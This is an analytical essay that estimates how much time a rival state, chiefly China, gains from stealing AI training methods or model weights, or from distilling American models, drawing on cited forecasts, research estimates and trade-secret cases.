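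Copying works in both directions too. American companies read Chinese papers and study Chinese models, and researchers move both ways between smaller and larger companies. Economists have tried to measure how much firms gain from each other's research. In one paper that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms in similar technologies raise their research spending by 10 per cent. Market value isn't computing power, so this is weak evidence about the size of m, but the effect doesn't look large enough to replace nine tenths of a company's chips.

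Epoch AI considers training on the leaders' outputs more promising. It guesses that this shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Overall, it thinks companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't keep up at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out that they could and calls its own evidence limited.

State theft differs from the ordinary copying that Epoch AI describes because the stolen methods flow mainly one way. A state that steals a method the leader already uses gains the full benefit and gives nothing back, so theft narrows a gap more than open exchange does. The state still has the same number of chips, however, and the AI Futures Project's forecast illustrates how much that matters. In its scenario, China steals both American methods and finished models but stays three to six months behind through 2028, because the United States has about 75 per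 cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. The scenario rests on its writers' assumptions, so it can't count as evidence.

### What a thief saves by skipping the search

A developer has to find a method, show that it works and then train a model with it. A thief can skip the search, so the value of a secret depends partly on how many resources the search took. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computation behind 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, based on the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

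Many of the 36 innovations needed little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Training GPT-3 took more than 7,000 times as many. Nine needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow a rival's algorithmic progress much, since the rival already has enough chips to make such discoveries.

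If he is right, a theft saves a capable state less than it might seem, because the state could have run the experiments itself. But published papers report mostly successful experiments, and Barnett acknowledges that his figures leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the papers built on and much of the later testing in larger models. They also leave out closed models and everything after pre-training. Among the innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

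Researchers at the University of Chicago were less optimistic in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. They reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is compatible with Barnett's result. The transformer took little compute to invent, but its advantage grows with the size of the model, so only a company that could afford large runs could learn how valuable it was. A thief who sees that the leader uses a method in its biggest model learns that the method is valuable without paying for those runs.

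A thief who steals a training method still has to train its own model. If a developer uses three quarters of its compute on experiments and a quarter on the final run, a thief with the same total compute who could skip every experiment would have four times as much for the final run. That is an m of 4, or about six months when A is 15. This is an upper limit for that split, because the thief needs some experiments to adapt the method to its own chips, software and data.

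### How GPT-3 spread

The spread of GPT-3 is a historical test. OpenAI published a paper on the 175-billion-parameter model in May 2020 but kept the weights private. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how other developers came to have similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta, the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, took 23 months. Everyone could read the same paper, so the difference came from each developer's money, chips, staff and interest.

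Cottier estimated what each company spent on computation. OpenAI spent about $12 million on its final training run and about $49 million on the whole project, including trial and error. Meta spent $1.7 million on its final run and about $6 million on the whole project. Newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient, probably account for most of the drop in cost. OpenAI's whole project cost about four times as much as its final run, and Meta's still cost about three and a half times as much, even with the paper to work from. The estimates are too rough for the gap between these ratios to mean much, but they provide no evidence that a published method removes most of the experiments.

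Publication itself probably helped, because the paper showed that very large language models were worth building. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips for one. Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped them up by six months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 18. This is an estimate of time saved in exactly the sense that matters here, and in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* he shows part of the reasoning behind it. He first asked when experts would have expected a model as large as GPT-3 and answered in three ways:

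| Basis for the expected date | Months after GPT-3's actual release | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for leading models that are often ten times larger than average | 2 | 50% |
| Remark by a researcher who had trained large models | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average puts GPT-3 11 months ahead of expectations, with an interval from 5 to 17. Cottier combined this with other evidence to estimate that GPT-3 accelerated two particular companies by six months, with an interval from 1 to 18. That evidence included a DeepMind researcher's statement that work on large models there had begun before GPT-3 but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier couldn't tell whether the companies had responded to the paper, to rumours before it or to the excitement afterwards. Two readings of the same trend put the counterfactual date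 almost two years apart, so the interval from 1 to 18 months doesn't look too wide.

Cottier gives no such figure in months for compute or talent, but he ranks them as the biggest and second-biggest obstacles to building a model like GPT-3. Free computing power helped smaller groups a great deal. The cloud company CoreWeave gave it to EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, whose model still had only 20 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. French research agencies provided three million euros' worth for BLOOM, which did reach GPT-3's size. Meta and several other developers also avoided some of the engineering by building on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's published code for training large models.

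His estimate for talent allows a rough conversion. He thought a developer with about 10 million dollars for computation could replicate GPT-3 with around four people who together had two years of experience in training large models. With 2 million dollars, only the three to seven best laboratories had the people and hardware to do it. Excellent staff and their own computing clusters were therefore worth about a fivefold increase in the compute budget, which converts to seven months at fifteenfold growth a year. Staff alone would account for less, because part of the fivefold difference comes from owning the hardware.

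The GPT-3 case also shows how publication limits the time a theft can save. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held the paper back for about four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine. A thief who took GPT-3's recipe at the start of that delay would have had it about four months before everybody else. In 2022 Cottier thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the leading developers would become more secretive. Since then they have published much less about their best models, so a thief today can expect a longer head start.

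### Departing staff and trade-secret cases

A researcher who changes employer may go on finding better methods, which would raise the recipient's growth rate A, whereas a stolen document multiplies its effective compute only once. For example, if a group of recruits raises a state's algorithmic progress from 3 times a year to 3.6 times, A rises from 15 to 18. A model that would have taken a year then takes 11.2 months, and one that would have taken three years takes 33.7 months. The saving is less than a month at first but keeps growing for as long as the recruits stay productive.

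Nobody seems to have measured how many months stolen algorithms or know-how save, and the available evidence is anecdotal. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. If the rumour is true, a stolen description of a method can be nearly worthless to a developer with expert staff once the leader has shown the result. Weapons programmes, where hands-on experience has often mattered more than documents, may be a poor guide to AI, where a few sentences can convey a lot of useful knowledge.

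Criminal cases give a firmer record of what people took. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google employee, of copying large amounts of confidential information in 2022 and 2023. Toner describes him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned Google's TPUs, the chips it designs for AI. After Ding's arrest in 2024, Aschenbrenner had cited the case as an example of China's industrial espionage and called the stolen material "key AI code".

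Unlike code, chip designs have no m in the formula, because they don't make a training run more efficient on the chips a state already has. They could increase its supply of chips, but Toner points out that they are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. A state without that access might save little time on its AI models, however many designs it had.

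Trade-secret prosecutions rarely show how much time anyone saved, partly because prosecutors don't have to prove that a foreign company built anything sooner. They must prove that the defendant took trade secrets, and with what knowledge or intent. An arrest may also come before anybody has used the material. Intrusions provide even less evidence. Outsiders can't see what the 2023 intruder did with OpenAI's secrets, and any recipient has good reason to hide how they were used.

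Even if Ding's files had reached a Chinese chip designer, an analyst would still need to know three things that the verdict does not establish: which files the designer's engineers used, what those engineers already knew, and when they would have finished the same chip without the files.

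## What stolen model weights are worth

Stolen weights give a state a finished model immediately, whereas a stolen training method helps only after a training run has finished. The copy's advantage fades as the state's own models catch up. The weights also reveal little about how to train the next model, because they contain neither the training data nor the results of the experiments that led the developer to its methods. The state can train the copy further, but it needs its own training method to build a successor from scratch.

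### A worked example

Suppose a follower would need seven months to match a model that the leader has just finished. If it instead has a stolen copy running in three months, it gets the capability four months early.

The follower keeps part of this gain if the copy speeds up its research. If its engineers work 1.3 times as fast for those four months, they get through 5.2 months of ordinary work, and the follower ends up about 1.2 months ahead of where it would have been. In general:

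months early = L − D

lasting gain = (L − D) × (s − 1)

L is how long the follower, working alone, would take to match the model, and D is the time between the leader finishing the model and the follower running the copy. The multiplier s is the follower's research speed with the copy divided by its speed without it.

The 1.2-month estimate is right only if the follower's research would have stayed at its old pace without the stolen weights. But its own equivalent model, arriving in the seventh month, might also have made its research 1.3 times as fast. It would then have done those 1.2 months of work in about 0.9 months, so each later model arrives only about 0.9 months sooner. The correction is small here, but with a multiplier of 2 it cuts the lasting gain from four months to two.

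L and D are both counted from when the leader finishes the model, while most published gaps are counted from its release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June, although selected customers had a preview in April. If the leader in the example keeps each model to itself for two months, and the follower trails its releases by seven months, L is nine months. A copy that is running three months after the leader finishes the model is then six months early, and the lasting gain rises to 1.8 months.

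A copy of a released model is worth less if the state could have paid to use the original, but states can't always do that. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that China would have to steal the Mythos model to find out what it could do (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

### What limits the gain

Every running copy of a model occupies chips, and using a model as a large research staff takes many copies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times the computing power available to an ordinary user. A state with few chips could have the leader's best model and still get only a fraction of the work out of it. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that American export controls also make computing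 about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies.

Chips that run the stolen copy can't train models or run experiments at the same time. Suppose the follower in the example sets aside a tenth of its chips for the copy and its research slows by a tenth as a result. The multiplier drops from 1.3 to 1.17, and the lasting gain from 1.2 months to 0.7. If it sets aside a quarter, the gain disappears. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since a sensible manager would cancel the least useful experiments first.

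The chip limit matters less when a state needs to run only a few copies of the model. Lohn singles out cyber security, where the best models have begun to give their holders a tactical advantage. A state that wanted a stolen model mainly to find flaws in an opponent's software might still gain most of the four months with a modest number of chips.

Getting the copy to run well also takes engineering, particularly if the thief's chips differ from the ones the developer designed its software for. Each month of delay takes a month off the early access and 0.3 months off the lasting gain, and after seven months a copy gives the follower in the example nothing it couldn't have built itself. Experience matters too. Lohn's example is the machine that prints the most advanced chips, which is hard to build from stolen designs and harder to keep running without the engineers who know its faults. He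 expects this obstacle to shrink because companies are now writing down what their staff know so that AI agents can use it, and thieves can copy those records.

A state that steals a model's weights also doesn't get the improvements that customers get when the developer fixes faults or trains the model further. The theft may prompt the developer to tighten its security, so the state can't count on stealing the next version.

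### What a copy adds to the thief's own models

A state that holds the weights can generate as many outputs as its chips allow and train its own models on those outputs, without having to get past the developer's limits and monitoring as a customer using public access would. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* points to DeepSeek, which transferred the reasoning skills of its R1 model to smaller ones. Chinese companies could do the same with an unreleased American model, and the smaller models would need fewer chips to run.

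This would loosen the limit, but The Cipher Brief goes too far in claiming that it would let Chinese developers bypass export controls, because generating the outputs takes chips too. It would also turn some of the temporary benefit into a lasting one, since the state's engineers can keep improving a model they trained themselves. If the outputs cut two months from the work on the next model, the lasting gain in the example rises from 1.2 months to 3.2, provided the multiplier of 1.3 doesn't already include this help.

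### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the multiplier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test scores, computing data and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. As thezvi quotes its researchers, they concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

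METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores include three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had published lower figures in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it counts the newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

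The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying that details of the speed-up would give other developers "a road map", so he thinks this information could itself save a rival time.

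METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made the company about 1.8 times as fast. A thief would gain less, because its engineers already have AI models. If those models make them 1.4 times as fast, which is a guess, a copy of Anthropic's best model would raise their speed by a further factor of about 1.3 (1.8/1.4). With fewer chips than Anthropic, the gain would be smaller.

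The table gives the result for a follower that would need seven months to match the model alone.

| Copy runs after | Capability arrives early by | Lasting gain at 1.1 times the speed | At 1.3 times | At 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 0.6 months | 1.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 0.4 months | 1.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 0.1 months | 0.3 months | 0.8 months |

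Much larger multipliers circulate, but they are for individual employees rather than a whole company. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its strongest internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic also reports that its engineers contribute eight times as much code per day as they used to, but says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

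Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition, under which AI makes a company's labour four times as fast if the company would be just as happy to give up AI and have its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. Research also speeds up by less than labour does, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, a workforce 1,000 times larger, made up of AI systems as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times as fast.

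The multiplier seems to be rising, which makes each new model more valuable to steal than the last. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner allowed that stealing GPT-4's weights might not matter much, but he worried about the weights of later systems. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to make its models harder to steal by the time it reaches that threshold.

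In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, although Anthropic said in August that they had not. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the doubling threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

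A leader that speeds up also makes its models harder to match. Suppose the leader in the example doubles its pace for a year and the follower doesn't. The leader makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace while the follower makes 12, so the follower's deficit grows from seven months to 19. A copy of the leader's newest model that runs after three months would then arrive 16 months before the follower could match it. Real followers would probably use their own AI to speed up too, so 16 months is a high estimate.

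### Whether any state has stolen frontier weights

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Lohn's testimony of April 2026 lists what China is known or alleged to have acquired: researchers it attracted or pressured to return, billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, and the outputs of American models. He also mentions a recent leak of Anthropic's code, but that was the source code of a programming tool, not model weights.

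Lohn thinks China had little reason to steal weights until recently. In his view, its companies compete to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes, while American companies compete to build the most capable one. China has more reason to steal the weights of models with a real military or intelligence use, which their developers keep from the public.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a state would hide one and the victim might never notice or might keep quiet. Romeo Dean polled security professionals at workshops and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which he reads as a sign that current protection is far from adequate. He published the poll in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's month-by-month story of how AI might develop.

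### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, China is about six months behind until early 2027, when it steals the weights of Agent-2, the leading American company's best model. Dean grades how well companies protect their weights, from level 1 to level 5. A company at level 3 has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding a two-month attempt by a criminal syndicate or an insider, and level 5 offers the same protection against the most capable states. He puts American start-ups at level 2 until 2026 and expects them to reach level 3 that year, which is not enough to stop a state.

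The American government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company improve its security. By the end of 2027, the company's weights are protected at security level 5. China therefore gets one frontier model and then loses the opportunity to steal more. Methods leak for longer because many employees know them, and Dean doesn't expect them to be fully protected until 2028.

Even so, China stays three to six months behind in the scenario, because it has only a fifth as many chips as the United States. But American chips are spread over many companies, while China puts about two thirds of its chips into one national project. That project has 10 per cent of the world's supply, against 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American project. At the fifteenfold yearly growth used earlier, this lead of 1.5 to 2 times in computing power equals two or three months. The rest of the gap must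 have other causes, such as the time China needs to put stolen work to use or the better AI assistants of American researchers.

This result depends on several assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that the United States keeps enforcing its chip controls badly and that China pools nearly all its computing power by 2027. It calls these assumptions conservative, because relaxing either one widens the American lead. It also assumes that the crucial advances come in 2027 and 2028, before China can make enough advanced chips of its own. That timing favours the United States, and the AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if the advances came in the 2030s instead.

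A second theft would help little, because a state that is three months behind and needs three months to get a copy running gains nothing from the theft.

The scenario came out in April 2025, and some of it can now be compared with events. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were still releasing competing models in the spring and summer of 2026, so there was no visible sign of the single national project that begins forming around then in the scenario. Without that project, China would be further behind in computing power than it is in the scenario. thezvi reckons that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule, which would leave China less time to make its own chips.

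### Greenblatt's view

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks theft would leave the United States and China roughly equal except in computing power and perhaps in how well they use AI. He made this argument in early 2025 in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, when DeepSeek's releases had persuaded many people that China was catching up. If powerful AI arrives soon, he argued, American companies will not have secured their models in time, and China will probably steal both models and methods. If Chinese companies led and kept their models private, the United States would steal from them. The quality of China's own AI industry therefore matters less than it seems, though a stronger industry would need less time to adapt what it stole.

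Greenblatt expects theft to get harder as models improve. He thinks a state could easily take an AI that makes research labour ten times as fast, and would probably manage to take one that outperforms the best human experts. He expects security to be good enough to prevent theft by the time companies build systems far beyond that. Until then, computing power would be the main difference between the rivals, because AI would shorten the work of adapting stolen models. He concludes that export controls should cover chips for running models as well as those for training them.

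Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project reach different conclusions, but both expect theft to succeed and chips to decide the outcome. They differ mainly on how often theft succeeds. A state that can steal every new model trails only by the time it takes to get each copy running, which is three months in the worked example, however slow its own research is. If a state succeeds only once, it returns to its own pace of progress when the copy is outdated, but stays about a month ahead of where it would have been.

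Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. If the factor is about 2, as METR estimates, a stolen model and the chips to run it are worth more than his forecast implied, which strengthens his case for controlling the chips.

Such figures can be compared with the time that security measures take. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late, partly to protect its weights better. Six weeks is slightly more than the 1.2 months that the follower in the example permanently gains from one stolen model, and less than half of the 3.2 months it gains if the copy makes its research 1.8 times as fast. The delay also gives Anthropic time for safety work and may protect later models, which would be more valuable to a thief. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic can check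 the original or the new date.

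## What distillation is worth

A state can learn from a foreign model without stealing its weights. American AI companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that distillation has cut China's lag by about six and a half months. Some researchers who train language models think it matters much less.

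### What a stronger model's answers replace

Distillation saves computing power mainly in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem once in a thousand attempts. Its developer has to generate about a thousand attempts to get one success that the model can learn from. If the model first trains on correct solutions by a stronger model, it might succeed once in ten attempts, and the developer then needs only about ten. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the long search. These numbers are only an illustration, but generating attempts does take most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

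*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train a new one. The developer can have the stronger model write new training examples, train on its chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), have it remove errors and duplicates from existing data, or have it grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is most valuable when nobody can check an answer mechanically. Any computer can verify a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program still has all its features after being translated into another programming language.

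A company that distils a stronger model still needs computing power for pre-training, although the stronger model can improve the data, and it still needs reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that a model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's, so a company that wants to match the best models needs the chips and software to generate those attempts. A stronger model can help by grading them.

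IFP notes that the smaller a model is compared with the one it learns from, the less it gains from distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the result depends partly on the number of outputs and partly on the computing power available for training. A state with few chips therefore gets less from the same outputs.

American developers now hide most of the reasoning their models use to reach an answer. This protects mathematical skill from copying better than it protects programming skill. A customer who uses a model to write software has to receive the code and see many of the model's actions, as ChinaTalk notes, and can test whether the code works. In ChinaTalk's view, programming is also where Chinese companies have learned the most from American ones and come closest to matching them.

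### What experiments have found

Early experiments were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of data. Human raters judged the copies' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the copies had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and had closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The researchers concluded that closing the gap would take either an unwieldy amount of data or a better starting model.

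Later results were better than those from 2023. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to a study cited by the Hindustan Times. The examples came from a reasoning model and showed how to work through a problem. This probably explains much of the difference, because a student model can apply a method to new problems, which it can't do with a well-phrased answer.

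This experiment doesn't show how many months distillation saves. DeepSeek owned the stronger model and could read all its reasoning, which Chinese companies usually can't do with an American model. The student model was small, and its developers measured the gain on one kind of problem. Above all, the experiment compares a model before and after distillation. To estimate the time saved, an analyst would need to know how long the same team would have taken to reach 45.8 per cent by other means.

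DeepSeek also trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples to start from. The process was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly, but it learned to reason. Distillation therefore sped up something DeepSeek could already do without it.

The ideal experiment would train a leading Chinese model twice under identical conditions, with and without data from American models. CNAS explains that outsiders cannot run it because they lack access to the starting model, the developer's own data and the collected answers, and because the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI projects that such runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The result might also soon be out of date, because developers keep finding new uses for a stronger model's outputs.

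### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP works from computing power instead. ChinaTalk describes the estimate in three steps:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
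3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments suggests that distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

By the conversion formula, a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months if 12 × ln(16) / ln(A) = 13, so A, the yearly growth in effective compute, is about 13. That is slightly below the fifteenfold growth used earlier. Half that time, 6.5 months, corresponds to a 4-fold advantage, the square root of 16. 80,000 Hours likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

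Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to the average of seven that Epoch AI measured. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm the estimate, because other inputs also fit the measured gap. In a report of August 2026, IFP put the American advantage in computing power at about 10 times. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. The table shows the lead each ratio implies, and how much of that lead distillation and other help would have to account for if the real gap is 6.5 months.

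| Advantage in computing power | Lead if effective compute grows 13-fold a year | Left to explain | Lead if it grows 30-fold a year | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (IFP, in ChinaTalk) | 13.0 months | 6.5 months | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 times (IFP, August 2026) | 10.8 months | 4.3 months | 8.1 months | 1.6 months |
| 5.3 times (Federal Reserve) | 7.8 months | 1.3 months | 5.9 months | −0.6 months |

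The rate of 30 comes from the estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year. At that rate and the smallest ratio, China is further behind than its lack of chips implies, so the calculation leaves no speed-up to attribute to distillation.

The Federal Reserve's figure compares whole countries, but individual companies train models, so the 16-fold ratio between leading companies is more relevant. Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese companies combined also points to a large ratio. However, American companies serve more customers. According to 80,000 Hours, ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. If American companies use a larger share of their chips to serve customers, their advantage in research and training is less than 16-fold.

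The growth rate is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. A different ratio wouldn't refute the 6.5-month figure, which doesn't come from subtraction, but the figure does depend on how well DeepSeek's experiments represent what Chinese companies do with American models. By IFP's own argument about size, experiments with small students should understate what a large student gains. American companies also hide their models' reasoning, so experiments with an open teacher should overstate the gain, and nobody knows which error is larger.

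IFP's August report gives a slightly higher figure. It puts the American lead at about eight months and says countering distillation could add about seven more, "per a US industry estimate". American AI companies want Washington to act against distillation, so the industry's estimate is not neutral. The total of 15 months is also hard to reconcile with the report's tenfold advantage in computing power, which at 13-fold annual growth gives a lead of only 10.8 months. Either the advantage is larger than tenfold, or something besides computing power and distillation accounts for about four months.

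### From distillation to all foreign help

ChinaTalk estimated a counterfactual gap of 13 to 14 months by adding IFP's 6.5 months for distillation to the measured gap. It argues that the real gain is larger than 6.5 months because distillation is only one of several advantages. For example, a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks for perhaps a tenth of the price and spend the savings elsewhere.

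ChinaTalk also thinks release dates understate the American lead by about two months. Adding those two months brings the total to at least 15.5 months, so 13 to 14 is a low estimate by ChinaTalk's own reasoning. ChinaTalk takes 6.5 months of the total from IFP, so the total would be lower if IFP's growth rate or its ratio of computing power is too high.

The time China has saved by distilling also differs from the time it would lose if American companies stopped the distillation tomorrow. A Chinese company would still have the models it has already built and could keep learning from them. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company's model has absorbed an American model's skills, other Chinese companies can freely distil that model. But a company that relied on distillation may never have built its own infrastructure for producing training data. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven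 that some laboratories, short of chips and good data, distilled from Claude instead of building this infrastructure, "just to be fast". After a sudden cut-off, they would have to build it in a hurry, whereas without distillation they would have started years ago.

### The case for a smaller effect

Lambert doubts in Interconnects that distillation is crucial to how well Chinese companies train their models after pre-training, or that anyone can easily express its effect in months. Researchers have often found that answers from a particular model unexpectedly worsen the model trained on them. Working out how to use such answers is a research problem, and Lambert thinks Chinese companies are probably good at it. As reinforcement learning has grown, companies have also had to rely more on training with their own models' attempts.

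But Lambert also calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". A company with more money than chips can pay for answers generated on someone else's hardware. He therefore agrees with IFP about how distillation works and disagrees mainly about how much it is worth. Lambert gives no figure, but a company that already has a good reinforcement learning system might, for example, gain a factor of 1.5 instead of 4, which converts to about 1.9 months instead of 6.5 at IFP's growth rate.

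Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that companies should prevent distillation, but that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent". He thinks it doesn't fully explain how Chinese companies built top models. IFP's estimate is consistent with his view. If distillation makes up for a factor of 4 in computing power and American companies have 16 times as much, Chinese companies still have a fourfold disadvantage, and their position depends on their other strengths.

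China could also replace distillation with data from its own experts. American companies pay experts, through suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do this work, and its companies may distil mainly because a model's answers are cheaper and easier to obtain. If so, distillation saves money more than time, at least once a domestic supply exists. CNAS sees the small size of China's data industry as a sign of dependence on American models. Chinese companies may depend on those models now but be able to replace them in a year or two, in which case a cut-off would delay them by about that long.

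CNAS mainly argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't run such large campaigns unless they were worthwhile. It also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved public models on particular benchmarks, and Chinese researchers who describe their industry as reliant on shortcuts. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but not of how much, since a company would collect answers even if they saved it only a few weeks or a modest amount of money.

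CNAS concedes that the models' strengths and weaknesses don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and do worse on abstract puzzles. One would expect this if they had learned from American models, whose technical skills may be easier to extract, but also if Chinese companies had put their limited resources into commercially useful skills.

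### Why message counts don't convert into months

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on how much Chinese companies took from its models.

| Disclosure | Company | Messages or exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
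| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Three months |
| September 2026 | Five companies together | Over 180 million | Five months |

Interconnects quotes the February figures, and 80,000 Hours and the Hindustan Times report the September ones. All are Anthropic's own counts, which outsiders can't check. We also can't tell from them whether distillation grew tenfold in 2026, because no period is given for the February totals and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

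Lambert converts the February figures into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion. The Allen Institute fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on a set of 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would have been very reasonable. An equal third of the February total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, though CNAS describes the difference as orders of magnitude.

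The companies took unequal shares, however. Under Lambert's assumption, MiniMax collected 130 to 325 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.5 to 3.8 billion, fewer than in its R1 dataset. Lambert expects DeepSeek's share to have had a negligible effect on its next model, so DeepSeek probably gained the least from Claude.

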